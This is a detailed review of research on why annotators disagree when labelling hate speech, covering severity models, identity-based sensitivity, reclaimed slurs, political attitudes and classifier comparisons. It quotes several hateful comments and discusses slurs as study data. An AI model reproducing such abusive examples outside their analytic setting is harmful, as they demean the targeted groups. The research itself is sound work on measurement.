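Kennedy and colleagues published enough numbers for a worked example in the first version of their paper, *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning* (2020). The comment "Learn the fucking language you fucking useless immigrant" had a hatefulness score of 1.18, and the yes-or-no question about hate speech had a difficulty of 0.86. The question has only one step, so τ drops out, and the log-odds of a yes are 1.18 − 0.86 − α, or 0.32 − α.

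| Annotator's severity (α) | 0.32 − α | Odds of "yes" | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.32 | 3.74 | 79% |
| 0 | 0.32 | 1.38 | 58% |
| 1 | −0.68 | 0.51 | 34% |

The comment and question are the same in each row, yet one annotator would probably say yes and another no. Under a majority vote, the label might depend on which of them happened to receive the comment. The model accounts for the expected difference between them when scoring the comment. Kennedy and colleagues therefore argue that annotators need to be consistent, so that a single number describes how each of them uses the scale, but don't need to agree with one another.

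The software can estimate annotators' severity only if they rate some of the same comments. If one person gives low ratings to 20 comments that nobody else sees, there is no way to determine whether the person is severe or the comments are mild. Kennedy and colleagues therefore gave several annotators the same comments, and each annotator's 26 comments included six from a small reference set. Between 500 and 1,200 people rated each reference comment, which linked all the annotators in one network.

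Severity works much like the threshold in signal detection theory, but the Berkeley model has no correct answers to compare ratings against. It estimates a comment's hatefulness from the annotators' own ratings, and *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) reports that over 80% of the annotators identified as white. Adjusting for severity therefore cannot correct a mistake that most annotators share. If most white annotators overlooked a coded insult, for example, the comment would receive a low score, and the few people who recognised the insult would appear to have overreacted.

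Two choices by the corpus's creators may also have reduced the differences between annotators. The rating page underlined known slurs, and an annotator who moved the mouse over one saw which group it might insult. This made the labels better informed, but it also gave everyone some of the knowledge that might otherwise have distinguished members of the targeted group from other annotators. The team then removed about a quarter of the annotators for reasons such as working too fast, answering erratically, or rating far too harshly or leniently. Most of these checks catch careless work, but the last could also exclude someone who sincerely saw hatred almost everywhere or almost nowhere.

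### Sensitivity to comments about one's own group

A single severity figure cannot show whether an annotator is more lenient about some targets than others. In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (2022), Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues used the Berkeley corpus to find out. Unlike Larimore and colleagues, they could analyse Black annotators separately. (They mistakenly describe the earlier study as having compared white and Black annotators.)

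The researchers began with a comment that abused a Black woman and had been rated by more than 50 people. On average, Black annotators rated it more disrespectful, insulting, humiliating and hateful than white annotators did. The two groups gave similar answers about whether it called for violence. This suggests that the Black annotators weren't simply choosing higher numbers for every question, but a single comment cannot establish a general pattern.

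For a broader test, the team estimated each annotator's severity separately for comments about Black people and comments about white people. It defined the annotator's lean as the severity for comments about white people minus the severity for comments about Black people. An annotator with a severity of 0.5 for comments about white people and 0.1 for comments about Black people has a lean of 0.4. She is readier to find hate in comments about Black people, after the model allows for how hateful the comments are.

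Among the 4,276 annotators who had rated both kinds of comment, the median lean was 0.35 for Black annotators and −0.03 for white annotators, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.00013). Leans are on a logarithmic scale, so a lean of 0.35 multiplies the odds of a more hateful answer by 1.42, and a lean of −0.03 multiplies them by 0.97. Sachdeva and colleagues write that Black annotators were "1.42 times more likely" to find hateful content in comments about Black people, but 1.42 multiplies the odds, not the probability. If an annotator had a 50% chance of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers for a comment about white people, the chance for an equally hateful comment about Black people would be 59% with the Black median lean and 49% with the white median lean.

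The meaningful result is the difference between the two groups. The 0.97 doesn't show that white annotators are even-handed, because they made up most of the pool. The comments' scores therefore largely reflect their ratings, and their typical lean would probably be close to zero in any case. One sentence in the paper describes both groups as more lenient about comments targeting their own group, but this is evidently an error, since the paper's results show the opposite.

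Leans also varied widely within each group. Many Black and white annotators were more sensitive to comments about the other group than to comments about their own. Some of this variation is probably noise. The team had 27,019 ratings of comments about Black or white people, so the 4,276 annotators rated at most about six such comments each on average. With so few, a couple of unusual answers can change someone's lean considerably.

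Annotators' sensitivity to comments about Black people varied with several characteristics besides race. Liberals were more sensitive than conservatives, non-religious annotators more than Christians, women more than men, and queer annotators more than straight annotators. Income and education made no significant difference. The correlations between being Black and being liberal, non-religious, female or queer were all below 0.1, so the racial composition of these groups is unlikely to explain these differences.

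A second analysis kept one severity figure per annotator and added a personal adjustment for each target group. Many annotators showed no difference in severity between target groups. Among the rest, Black annotators were again more often sensitive to comments about Black people, and white annotators to comments about white people. The two methods gave similar results for individual annotators, with a correlation of 0.77. Because both methods used the same ratings, their agreement makes an error in the method less likely but adds no new evidence about the annotators.

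The team then estimated an adjustment for every combination of eight annotator groups and eight target groups, using 55,603 ratings of comments about any racial group. White, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern annotators were significantly more likely to find hateful content in comments about their own group. Latino annotators were not, even though the corpus had plenty of their ratings, and the team suggests they may vary more in how they react to such comments. There were too few Native American and Pacific Islander annotators to draw a firm conclusion about them.

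These results are better evidence of a racial difference than the topic gaps in the tweet study, because the model accounts for severity and compares annotators' reactions to different targets. But the annotators themselves marked which groups each comment was about, and they agreed only moderately about racial targets (alpha = 0.67). If some didn't realise that a coded remark was about Black people, the analysis could have left out the comments on which insiders and outsiders differ most.

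Agreement figures would not have revealed the pattern. Black and white annotators had similar alphas on most questions. On the hate-speech question, alpha was lower across all annotators (0.54) than among Black (0.65) or white annotators (0.69) alone, as one would expect if race divided them. But on the question about inferior status, alpha was higher across all annotators (0.44) than within either group (0.41 and 0.31).

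### Which meanings each group responds to

Ostrowicki and Plisiecki (2026), in *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, looked for the words or ideas that produce a difference in sensitivity between white annotators and annotators of colour. They used 44,813 records from the Berkeley corpus, each pairing one annotator with one comment about people of colour.

Ostrowicki and Plisiecki's method starts with word vectors, lists of numbers that a program assigns to words so that words used in similar contexts have similar numbers. "Rat" and "cockroach" are close together, for example, and both are far from "songwriter". They took a weighted average of the vectors of the words in each comment and condensed the result to 62 numbers. They then fitted a model much like Larimore and colleagues' third one, but used these numbers instead of topics. The weights on the numbers define a direction in which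 comments become more hateful, and the interaction terms allow this direction to differ between white annotators and annotators of colour. To interpret a direction, they looked up the words nearest to each end.

White and non-white annotators mostly followed the same pattern. Both groups tended to give high hate scores to posts with slurs, vermin metaphors or talk of killing, and low scores to thoughtful discussion of race and praise for the achievements of people of colour. The whole model accounted for 66% of the variation in scores. The interaction between annotator race and the meaning of the post was statistically significant, but it accounted for only 1.9% of the variation left unexplained by the shared pattern and annotator race, or about 0.65% of the total.

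According to Ostrowicki and Plisiecki, white annotators were relatively more sensitive to words about attacks, disease and accusations of racism. Annotators of colour were relatively more sensitive to emotional commentary on race and to comments containing Spanish words, including some comments about conflicts within Latino communities. This would fit Carter and Murphy's conclusion that white Americans focus on blatant racism and miss subtler forms.

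However, most of the themes changed when Ostrowicki and Plisiecki repeated the analysis with another set of word vectors, although the interaction was almost as large, at 1.7%. White annotators appeared more sensitive to academic and medical language this time, while annotators of colour appeared more sensitive to words about cars, film premieres and consumer technology. Only the Spanish words were common to both analyses. The researchers therefore treat the themes as exploratory.

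A more serious problem is that each comment has a single hate score, which combines the answers of everyone who rated it after adjusting for their severity. One of the corpus's creators explained this in *hatespeech 3-class column*, a discussion on Hugging Face, the website that hosts the data. For example, four people answered ten questions each about the comment "white people are trash", and their 40 answers produced a score of 0.46. All four annotators' records contain that number, even if one of them found the comment vile and another found it harmless.

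A white annotator and an annotator of colour who rated the same comment therefore have identical scores in the analysis. Ostrowicki and Plisiecki report that white annotators "assigned" slightly higher scores on average, 0.07 against 0.03, but no annotator assigned these scores, and the figures show only that the comments white annotators rated had slightly higher scores. Each annotator's answers contribute to a comment's score, so the scores might still slightly reflect a real difference between the groups. But the interaction could also arise because the two groups happened to rate different comments, or because they disagreed about which comments were about people of colour.

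The significance tests don't resolve this, because they treat all 44,813 records as independent. A reference comment can appear hundreds of times with the same text and score, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Ostrowicki and Plisiecki acknowledge that they didn't account for repeated annotators and comments. They also report 32,900 records from white annotators and 8,861 from the others, which is about 3,000 short of the total, and they don't explain the gap.

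The study therefore provides little evidence about which meanings white annotators and annotators of colour respond to differently. Researchers could test this better by repeating the analysis with each annotator's own answers to the ten questions in place of the shared score. The public release has 135,556 records and includes those answers, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech*.

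## Members of the targeted group compared with outsiders

Members of some targeted groups label posts about their own group as more hateful than outsiders do, while members of other groups label them as less hateful. Sachdeva and colleagues found that Black annotators in the Berkeley corpus were more sensitive to comments about Black people. In *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2024) used the same corpus to compare members' and outsiders' labels for the same posts across 29 racial, religious, age, gender and sexual groups. The labels differed significantly for 16 groups. Members gave more hateful labels than outsiders in ten of these groups and less hateful labels in the other six.

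Most of the differences were modest. Giorgi and colleagues looked at cases where members and outsiders disagreed, took the share in which members gave the more hateful label, and subtracted the share in which outsiders did. The result was usually between −0.25 and 0.25. At 0.25, members gave the more hateful label in 62.5% of disagreements.

Ordinary loyalty could explain why members of some groups flag more than outsiders, though it cannot explain why members of other groups flag less. *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (2025) describes an experiment with supporters and opponents of vaccination. Participants flagged 55.3% of abusive comments aimed at their own side and 49.4% of those aimed at the other. Both supporters and opponents flagged more when their own side was the target, so people don't need a shared history of slurs and discrimination to defend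 their group.

### Three pools rating the same comments

Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, had three pools of raters judge the same 25,500 news comments. The researchers, from Google and its Jigsaw unit, hired a company to recruit English-speaking Americans aged 18 to 35. Raters in one pool identified as African American, those in another as LGBTQ, and those in the control pool as neither. The control pool therefore differed from an ordinary crowd, which would have included some people from both groups.

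Candidates had to answer at least 75% of the screening questions about toxicity correctly, and the company chose the highest scorers. The researchers left ambiguous comments about the two groups out of the screening to avoid teaching anyone a "right" answer. Even so, the screening favoured people who already shared Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, which may have made the pools more alike.

A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and the rest mentioned neither. Five people from each pool rated every comment on a scale from −2 ("very toxic") to 1 ("not toxic"). They also judged whether it was an identity attack, an insult, profanity or a threat. The table gives the odds ratios for the other two pools compared with the control pool. A ratio above 1 means the pool was more likely than the control pool to flag a comment.

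| Question | African American pool | LGBTQ pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 1.01 (not significant) | 1.04 |
| Identity attack | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| Insult | 0.94 | 1.08 |
| Profanity | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Threat | 1.40 | 1.22 |

Most of these differences are tiny. If the control pool flagged 10% of comments as identity attacks, an odds ratio of 1.06 would mean that the African American pool flagged about 10.5%. The model also had only three terms, too few to adjust for each rater's severity, so even the statistically significant differences are less certain than they look.

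A bigger problem is that the ratios appear to cover all 25,500 comments, including those about the other group or about neither group. African American raters could have been more sensitive than the control pool to comments about Black people and less sensitive to other comments, and these ratios would not show it.

Goyal and colleagues also compared the pools' average toxicity ratings for individual comments. The African American and control pools differed by at least a point on 12.4% of comments, and the LGBTQ and control pools on 12.5%. These differences went in both directions. But if ratings of the same comment had a standard deviation of one point, two pools with identical views would differ by a point or more on over a tenth of comments. Goyal and colleagues don't report splitting one pool at random and comparing the halves, which would have shown how much disagreement to expect by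 chance.

The researchers found that 71% of the comments with large gaps mentioned an identity group, compared with about 49% of those on which the averages matched exactly. They took this as evidence that raters from the relevant group are essential for such comments. However, they had chosen two-thirds of the comments because they mentioned one of the two groups, so 71% is only slightly more than one would expect if large gaps had nothing to do with identity.

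Goyal and colleagues then trained three classifiers, one on each pool's ratings, and tested them alongside Perspective API. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Test set | Control | African American | LGBTQ | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial sentences | 0.973 | 0.972 | 0.987 | 0.994 |
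| HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate-speech classifiers | 0.746 | 0.709 | 0.792 | 0.664 |
| Civil Comments, the source of the news comments | 0.903 | 0.914 | 0.869 | 0.974 |

The LGBTQ pool's classifier did best of the four on HateCheck and worst on Civil Comments. Goyal and colleagues emphasise that specialised pools can produce better classifiers than much larger datasets labelled by random annotators. But the control pool's classifier also beat Perspective on HateCheck, so the raters' identity cannot fully explain this advantage. The scores also don't show which classifier best reflects the views of Black or LGBTQ people, because other annotators supplied the correct answers for the tests.

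Another result suggests that annotators from different minority groups are not interchangeable. The researchers tested how well each classifier distinguished harmless sentences containing an identity term from toxic sentences without it. The LGBTQ pool's classifier did better than the control pool's with "gay", "queer" and "homosexual", while the African American pool's did worse than the control pool's with "gay" and "queer".

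### Missed and amplified harm

For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) took 2,520 posts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minorities, and recruited 828 people in the United States to rate them through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The posts were about women and about Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ, Mexican and Muslim people. Three members of the group a post was about and three outsiders rated its toxicity from 1 to 5, and scores above 3 counted as toxic.

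The researchers called it **missed harm** when insiders consider a post toxic and outsiders don't, and **amplified harm** when the reverse is true. Both terms fit only if the insiders are right.

Insiders and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Overall, outsiders more often saw harm where insiders did not (amplified harm) than missed harm that insiders saw. Outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than insiders to posts about Black people, LGBTQ people and women, but lower ratings to posts about Asian people. Amplified harm was also the more common error for posts about Jewish people, while the two errors were closer to equally common for posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people.

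The 27.5% figure is weak evidence of a difference between insiders and outsiders, because two panels of three would reach different majority verdicts 26% of the time even if everyone had the same 25% chance of calling a post toxic. But chance alone would produce missed and amplified harm equally often, so the better evidence is that one error was more common than the other, and that which one was more common depended on the group.

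The result for posts about Black people seems to contradict Sachdeva and colleagues, who found Black annotators more sensitive to such comments, but the studies asked different questions. Annotators of the Berkeley corpus described the comment itself, for example by saying whether it was insulting. Suvarna and colleagues asked how toxic a post would be to the target group, so insiders could draw on their own reactions while outsiders had to guess. Outsiders may have overestimated how much Black readers would mind.

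The studies also made different comparisons. Sachdeva and colleagues compared each annotator's severity across target groups, whereas Suvarna and colleagues compared insiders with outsiders without adjusting for how severely each annotator rated in general. If the outsiders rated everything severely, they would appear to amplify harm. The insiders were also an unusual sample. About 97% of the Black insiders were Christian and 34% were LGBTQ, and 90% of the Jewish insiders were men. Other members of the same groups might have rated differently.

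Suvarna and colleagues also tested whether a surrounding conversation changed the ratings. For each post, they used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to write a preceding comment and a reply in the style of the discussion site Reddit. One version placed the post in a hostile discussion and another in a harmless one. After removing unrealistic conversations, they had 4,302 posts with context.

Context reduced disagreement between insiders and outsiders about posts on Asian and Black people but increased it for the other six groups, mainly because outsiders missed more harm. Overall, outsiders still overstated harm more often than they missed it. Context also tended to change verdicts from harmless to toxic for posts about Black people, Muslims and women, and from toxic to harmless for posts about the other groups.

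These results combine hostile and harmless conversations, which should push ratings in opposite directions, so they don't show whether outsiders judge more like insiders once they know a post came from, say, a hostile thread.

The researchers recommend insiders' ratings as the gold standard for toxicity detection. To test this, they trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, on different labels and checked their ratings against insiders' verdicts on 669 new posts. The copy trained on insiders' labels matched those verdicts 75.2% of the time, compared with 72.3% for the copy trained on outsiders' labels and 74.9% for the one trained on a majority vote of everyone. The gap between the insider and majority-vote copies was two posts. The test also favoured the insider-trained copy, because insiders' verdicts counted as the correct answers.

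Perspective API agreed with insiders on only 58.6% of the posts, and OpenAI's moderation tool on 63.6%. Suvarna and colleagues suggest that such tools may rely too heavily on outsiders' labels. That can be at most part of the explanation, because the outsiders in their study mostly flagged too much by insiders' standards, while the tools often missed posts that insiders considered toxic.

### Coded insults and reclaimed slurs

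Raters can miss the harm in a coded insult because its hostility is implied. One comment in the study by Goyal and colleagues complained that a news story hadn't mentioned that "the killer was black and the victims were white". All five African American raters called it toxic, while none of the five control raters did. Readers familiar with claims that the press covers up Black crime will recognise the insinuation, but others may see only a statement of fact and a criticism of a journalist.

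*Activating the Annotator* (2026) describes a collection of posts chosen for their ambiguity, with no slurs, calls for harm or direct dehumanisation. A reader with lived experience of the targeted group would plausibly find a different meaning in them, not just react more strongly. In signal detection terms, such a reader has greater sensitivity and not only a lower threshold, so stricter instructions would not help outsiders recognise the insult.

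Reclaimed slurs, which are insults that some members of the targeted group have adopted to express friendship or pride, can cause the opposite error. An outsider who knows such a word mainly as an insult may treat its presence as proof of hate, while an insider may recognise a joke between friends. *Variationist* (2024), which demonstrates a tool for comparing how groups use language, offers tentative support from the Berkeley corpus. Its analysis of posts labelled hateful suggests that straight annotators may sometimes rely on a particular term to identify hate speech, while other annotators pay more attention to how the writer used it.

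Outsiders can also rate a post as more harmful than group members do when it contains no slur. In the study by Goyal and colleagues, four of the five control raters called "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, but none of the LGBTQ raters did. All five control raters but none of the African American raters objected to a sarcastic prediction that people would call a white man who had shot two police officers "mentally ill" instead of a terrorist. The African American raters may have read this as criticism of a racial double standard, and the control raters as an attack on white people. Goyal and colleagues picked these examples from the comments with the largest rating gaps, so they don't show how often such differences occur.

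Slurs probably explain little of the amplified harm in ModelCitizens, because ToxiGen was designed to contain implicit hate speech. Outsiders may instead have reacted to the mention of a vulnerable group, or tried to be careful on its behalf.

### How far members of a group agree

Insiders' ratings are simplest to use as the standard if insiders mostly agree. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, tested whether they do, using posts with the n-word, a homophobic slur (the "f-word") or the "b-word". They recruited annotators through professional networks for Black people, queer people and women in artificial intelligence, and each annotator belonged to a community that had reclaimed the word in the posts they rated. Six people rated 100 posts with the n-word, six rated 100 with the f-word, and nine rated 100 with the b-word.

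Annotators said whether each use was derogatory and what kind of reclamation, if any, it involved. They also said whether they would want a moderation system to report the post as hate speech, first if its author belonged to the group and then if the author didn't. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for their answers.

| Question | N-word | F-word | B-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
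| What kind of reclamation is it? | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Report it if the author is an insider? | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Report it if the author is an outsider? | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

Agreement was low on every question, partly because annotators saw short posts without the surrounding conversation, and a few posts used the f-word to mean cigarettes or the b-word to mean a dog. Annotators' cultural knowledge also varied. One took a post about wanting a "lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense.

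Annotators may also have followed different personal rules. They wanted to report 54% of the n-word posts if the author was an outsider, compared with 24% if the author was an insider, but they didn't agree on which outsiders' posts to report (alpha = −0.06). If three annotators reported every outsider who used the word and three reported none, each would be consistent, but every post would split them three to three, and alpha would be about −0.2. Showing them more of the conversation would not settle the disagreement, because it would be about the rule itself.

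Interviews with seven annotators showed differences in upbringing and in how people saw the group's boundaries. One had grown up in Nigeria, where other slurs were more common than the n-word. A trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-word because they thought it belonged more to gay men who are not trans. In a dataset, this person might count as an insider for any post about LGBTQ people, although they saw themselves as an outsider to this word.

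The 21 annotators in Chance and colleagues' study were enough to show that members of a community don't all think alike, but they were too few, and too unusual in their knowledge of AI, to show how divided each community is. The study also cannot establish its conclusion that a shared identity doesn't make annotators' labels more reliable, because it had no outsiders for comparison, and outsiders might have agreed even less.

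Disagreement within a group is a problem for any label that claims to represent "the group's view". The insiders' verdict on each ModelCitizens post comes from only three people. If 60% of a group considered a post toxic, a majority of three randomly chosen members would still rate it non-toxic about 35% of the time. Three insiders may well be enough to identify a coded insult that most of their group would recognise, but when the group is divided, as over reclaimed slurs, the label depends heavily on which three people rated the post.

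## Political views and racial attitudes

Two annotators of the same race may disagree about a post because they hold different beliefs about racism, free speech or good manners. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap and colleagues measured these beliefs in two studies of American annotators and compared them with the annotators' ratings.

In one study, 641 Mechanical Turk workers rated the same 15 posts. Five posts disparaged Black people, five were in African American English (AAE) and five contained swearing. The researchers chose posts that clearly fell into only one category. Although they made a special effort to recruit people of colour and conservatives, 85% of the participants were white and 13% were Black, and 59% were liberal and 29% were conservative.

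The other study was closer to an ordinary annotation project. Its 173 workers each rated about 18 of 571 posts from existing datasets. The team aimed to have two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black workers rate every post. In this study, a post could combine swearing or slurs with AAE or with contempt for Black people.

### Seven attitudes

Participants in both studies rated how offensive and how racist the posts were, and they answered questions about seven attitudes.

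| Attitude | What a high scorer thinks |
|---|---|
| Support for free offensive speech | People should be free to say things that offend others |
| Belief in the harm of hate speech | Offensive language frightens minorities and encourages discrimination |
| Racist beliefs | Racial minorities no longer face discrimination and demand too much |
| Traditionalism | Obedience, self-restraint, customs and respect for elders matter |
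| Language purism | There is a proper form of English, and people should use it |
| Empathy | Other people's feelings are easy to imagine and share |
| Altruism | Social justice and equality are important guiding principles |

Some of these names are broader than what the questions measured. The altruism score came from only two items, on social justice and equality, which are political ideals as well as signs of concern for others. Conservatives scored much lower on it than liberals (r = −0.515), but that doesn't show they were less generous.

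The team measured racist beliefs with the Modern Racism Scale, which John McConahay published in 1986. Few people will tell a researcher that they consider another race inferior, so the scale measures resentment and the denial of inequality instead. Participants rate how far they agree that discrimination against minorities is no longer a problem and that minorities are too demanding in their push for equal rights. They also rate statements that minorities have received more money, or more respect from the government and news media, than they deserve. Agreement with the last item, that the anger of minorities is easy to understand, lowers the score. Most participants in the 15-post study scored low.

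### Posts that disparage Black people

The table shows Pearson correlations between participants' attitudes and their average ratings of the five posts in each category of the 15-post study. A dash means the correlation was not significant.

| Attitude or politics | Anti-Black posts rated racist | AAE posts rated racist | Swearing rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.574 | 0.089 | – |
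| Belief in the harm of hate speech | 0.528 | – | – |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.467 | – | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.441 | 0.076 (p < 0.075) | 0.171 |
| Altruism | 0.441 | – | – |
| Empathy | 0.286 | – | – |
| Traditionalism | −0.237 | – | 0.252 |
| Language purism | −0.167 | – | 0.106 |

People with more racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less racist, as did conservatives and people who supported the freedom to say offensive things. Ratings of how offensive the posts were followed the same pattern, but the correlations were slightly weaker.

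Race made less difference than these attitudes. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white participants 3.59, a small gap (d = 0.30). Their answers to the question about racism did not differ significantly. This seems to contradict the psychologists' findings, but white Mechanical Turk workers are not typical white Americans. The study also had only about 83 Black participants, too few to detect a small difference reliably.

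The correlation with racist beliefs is harder to interpret because the Modern Racism Scale overlaps with conservatism. Someone who opposes government help for any group on principle might agree that minorities demand too much, without disliking them. In this study, scores on the scale correlated with conservative politics at 0.703, so the scale might only be measuring political views.

The published correlations offer a partial reply. A partial correlation estimates how closely two things go together among people who are alike on a third. Writing b for racist beliefs, c for conservatism and r for racism ratings, the partial correlation between beliefs and ratings is

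(r<sub>br</sub> − r<sub>cr</sub> × r<sub>bc</sub>) / √[(1 − r<sub>cr</sub>²)(1 − r<sub>bc</sub>²)]

With the figures above, this is (−0.574 + 0.441 × 0.703) / √(0.806 × 0.506), or about −0.41. Swapping conservatism and racist beliefs in the calculation gives only −0.06. Among people with similar politics, those with more racist beliefs still saw less racism, while conservatives and liberals with similar racist beliefs gave nearly the same ratings. This suggests that the scale captures something about race that political leaning does not. The comparison somewhat favours the scale, though, because five questions usually measure an attitude more precisely than a liberal or conservative label does.

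Another problem is that some of the posts closely resemble the scale's items. One post plays down anti-Black racism by comparing it with the past treatment of Italians, and another complains about not getting government benefits "just for being white". A person who agrees with the scale's items about discrimination and undeserved gains will probably agree with these posts too, and people rarely call their own opinions racist. The correlation of −0.574 may therefore partly reflect participants' consistency in their opinions about race, and it doesn't show that people with racist beliefs would overlook a slur.

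The links were much weaker in the 571-post study. For ratings of racism in anti-Black posts, the coefficient was −0.185 for racist beliefs, 0.154 for belief in the harm of hate speech, and −0.138 for support for free offensive speech. The last of these narrowly missed significance, and conservatism had no significant link with these ratings.

Some of this drop comes from differences in method. The 15-post study averaged each person's ratings of five posts, which evens out random variation, while the 571-post study analysed single ratings. If ratings of any two of the five posts correlated at 0.4, for example, the correlation between racist beliefs and the rating of a single post would have been about −0.41 instead of −0.574. The 571-post study also measured each attitude with one question instead of a full scale, which adds more noise.

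The posts may also matter. None of the five anti-Black posts in the smaller set contained a slur or swearing, and some readers could defend them as a preference or a joke. Some of the 113 anti-Black posts in the larger set contained slurs, and attitudes may make less difference when a post is plainly hostile. In any case, −0.185 is probably a better guide than −0.574 to how much an annotator's racist beliefs would affect a rating in an ordinary dataset.

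### African American English and swearing

Sap and colleagues expected white annotators to rate posts in African American English (AAE) as more toxic than Black annotators would, but they found no significant racial difference in either study. In the 15-post study, the gap in offensiveness ratings was 0.14 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.23, so a gap as large as the one for anti-Black posts remains possible. They also note that opinions of AAE vary among Black Americans.

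In the 571-post study, conservatives rated AAE posts as more offensive (0.143) and more racist (0.206), and traditionalists also rated them as more offensive. Supporters of free offensive speech tended to see less racism in anti-Black posts, but they rated AAE posts as more racist (0.217), so their ratings did not reflect a general reluctance to call things racist.

The team suggests that some annotators rated AAE posts as racist because they recognised the writers as Black and thought that any reference to race was racist. Another possible explanation is that these annotators were reacting to particular words. The link between conservatism and racism ratings was much stronger (0.465) among AAE posts that contained the reclaimed form of the n-word. A reader who believes that nobody should use the word may call such a post racist regardless of who wrote it.

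The AAE posts in the 15-post study contained no swearing or slurs, and there the links nearly disappeared. Racist beliefs correlated with racism ratings at only 0.089, and no attitude had a significant link with offensiveness. This suggests that much of the conservatives' strictness in the 571-post study was a reaction to vulgar words or the n-word rather than to the dialect's grammar. (Telling annotators about a writer's dialect can also change their ratings.)

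Conservatives were evidently not the only participants who tended to see racism in harmless AAE posts. In the 15-post study, participants rated the AAE posts as slightly more racist than the posts with swearing, although neither set was about race. The difference was significant among white participants and among liberals, but not among Black participants or conservatives. There were about twice as many liberals as conservatives, so a similar difference among conservatives would have been harder to detect.

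For the posts with swearing, offensiveness ratings rose with traditionalism (0.252), conservatism (0.171) and language purism (0.106). No attitude was linked to how racist people considered these posts, which included complaints about non-racial subjects such as mosquito bites.

The same annotator can therefore be lenient about one kind of text and strict about another. On average, an annotator whose traditionalism is one standard deviation above the mean would rate the offensiveness of the anti-Black posts about 0.21 standard deviations below the mean and that of the swearing about 0.25 above it. If a team estimated a single severity score for that annotator from both sets of posts, the two tendencies would nearly cancel out, and the annotator would look typical. Replacing traditionalists with less traditional annotators would raise a dataset's offensiveness ratings for racist posts and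 lower them for swearing.

### Whose ratings Perspective API matched

In October 2021, Sap and colleagues obtained Perspective API's toxicity scores for the 571 posts. They split the annotators by politics, gender, race, and whether they scored high or low on each attitude, then checked which group's ratings in each split were closer to Perspective's scores.

For anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated with racism ratings at 0.29 among annotators high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 among those low in them (p = 0.056). For posts in African American English, the scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of women, language purists and traditionalists than with those of men and people low in purism or traditionalism. The correlation was also slightly stronger for white annotators than for Black annotators, but that difference was not quite significant.

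The team concluded that Perspective seemed to underestimate the toxicity of anti-Black posts, much as annotators with racist beliefs did. A correlation cannot show underestimation, because it would stay the same if all of Perspective's scores were doubled. The comparison also set Perspective's toxicity scores against annotators' ratings of racism, so even the higher correlation was weak.

The team made 80 such comparisons and marked the 20 with a p-value below 0.1. Chance alone would produce about eight, so some of the differences are probably real, but it is hard to say which. The team called the analysis a pilot study. Nobody will be able to repeat it on the live service once Jigsaw shuts Perspective down.

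### Stereotypes about the targeted group

Annotators' views of a group may also affect how readily they see an attack on it. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023) asked 857 American adults, about half Democrats and half Republicans, to rate typical members of eight groups, including African Americans, immigrants, Muslims, women and liberals. The researchers averaged ratings of friendliness, helpfulness and peacefulness into a warmth score and used ratings of intelligence to measure competence.

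Participants then read a definition of hate speech and labelled 56 posts from Gab, a social network, seven about each group. The researchers had chosen posts on which trained annotators had disagreed. Participants labelled 3% more of the posts about a group as hate speech for every extra point in the group's competence rating on the eight-point scale. Warmth made no significant difference.

This effect is small. If an annotator who rated a group's intelligence at 3 labelled three of its seven posts hateful, one who rated it at 8 would be expected to label about three and a half. Davani and colleagues suggest that people are more protective of groups they respect and tend to ignore attacks on those they consider incompetent. The result fits that explanation, but the study did not test it, and a single question about intelligence is a crude measure of a stereotype.

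The researchers found the opposite pattern in the full dataset of 27,665 Gab posts, which 18 trained annotators had labelled. Here they measured how competent a group is stereotyped to be by how close its name was to words about competence in a word-vector model. Posts that mentioned groups stereotyped as *less* competent were more likely to have a majority label of hate speech. The annotators were mostly young, educated and liberal, and their training had emphasised the harm that hate speech does to marginalised groups, so they may have been especially alert to it. But Gab's users may also have posted more hatred about those groups, in which case the labels could be correct. The 56-post experiment avoided this problem because everyone labelled the same posts.

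All three types of classifier that the researchers trained on the Gab labels also flagged more harmless posts as hateful when the posts were about groups that the word vectors associated with coldness and incompetence. The annotators' stereotypes may not have caused these errors, because a classifier can learn to treat a group's name as a sign of hate speech if the name often appears in hateful posts.

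### Sexist attitudes

Studies of sexism show that the political pattern for anti-Black posts does not hold for every kind of prejudice. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023) had 109 US Mechanical Turk workers label tweets for hate speech against women. Three of the researchers, including an expert on discrimination and free-speech law, had already agreed that 50 of the 140 tweets were hateful. Each worker labelled 15 tweets as "hate speech" or "not hate speech", and another 15 as "not hate speech" or one of five types of hate speech.

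Right-leaning workers labelled 41.5% of tweets as hate speech in the yes-or-no task, compared with 28.9% for left-leaning workers. Right-leaning workers also agreed with the experts less often (62.6% against 70.3%). Most of the tweets were not hateful by the experts' standard, so a worker who never chose "hate speech" would have agreed with the experts about 64% of the time.

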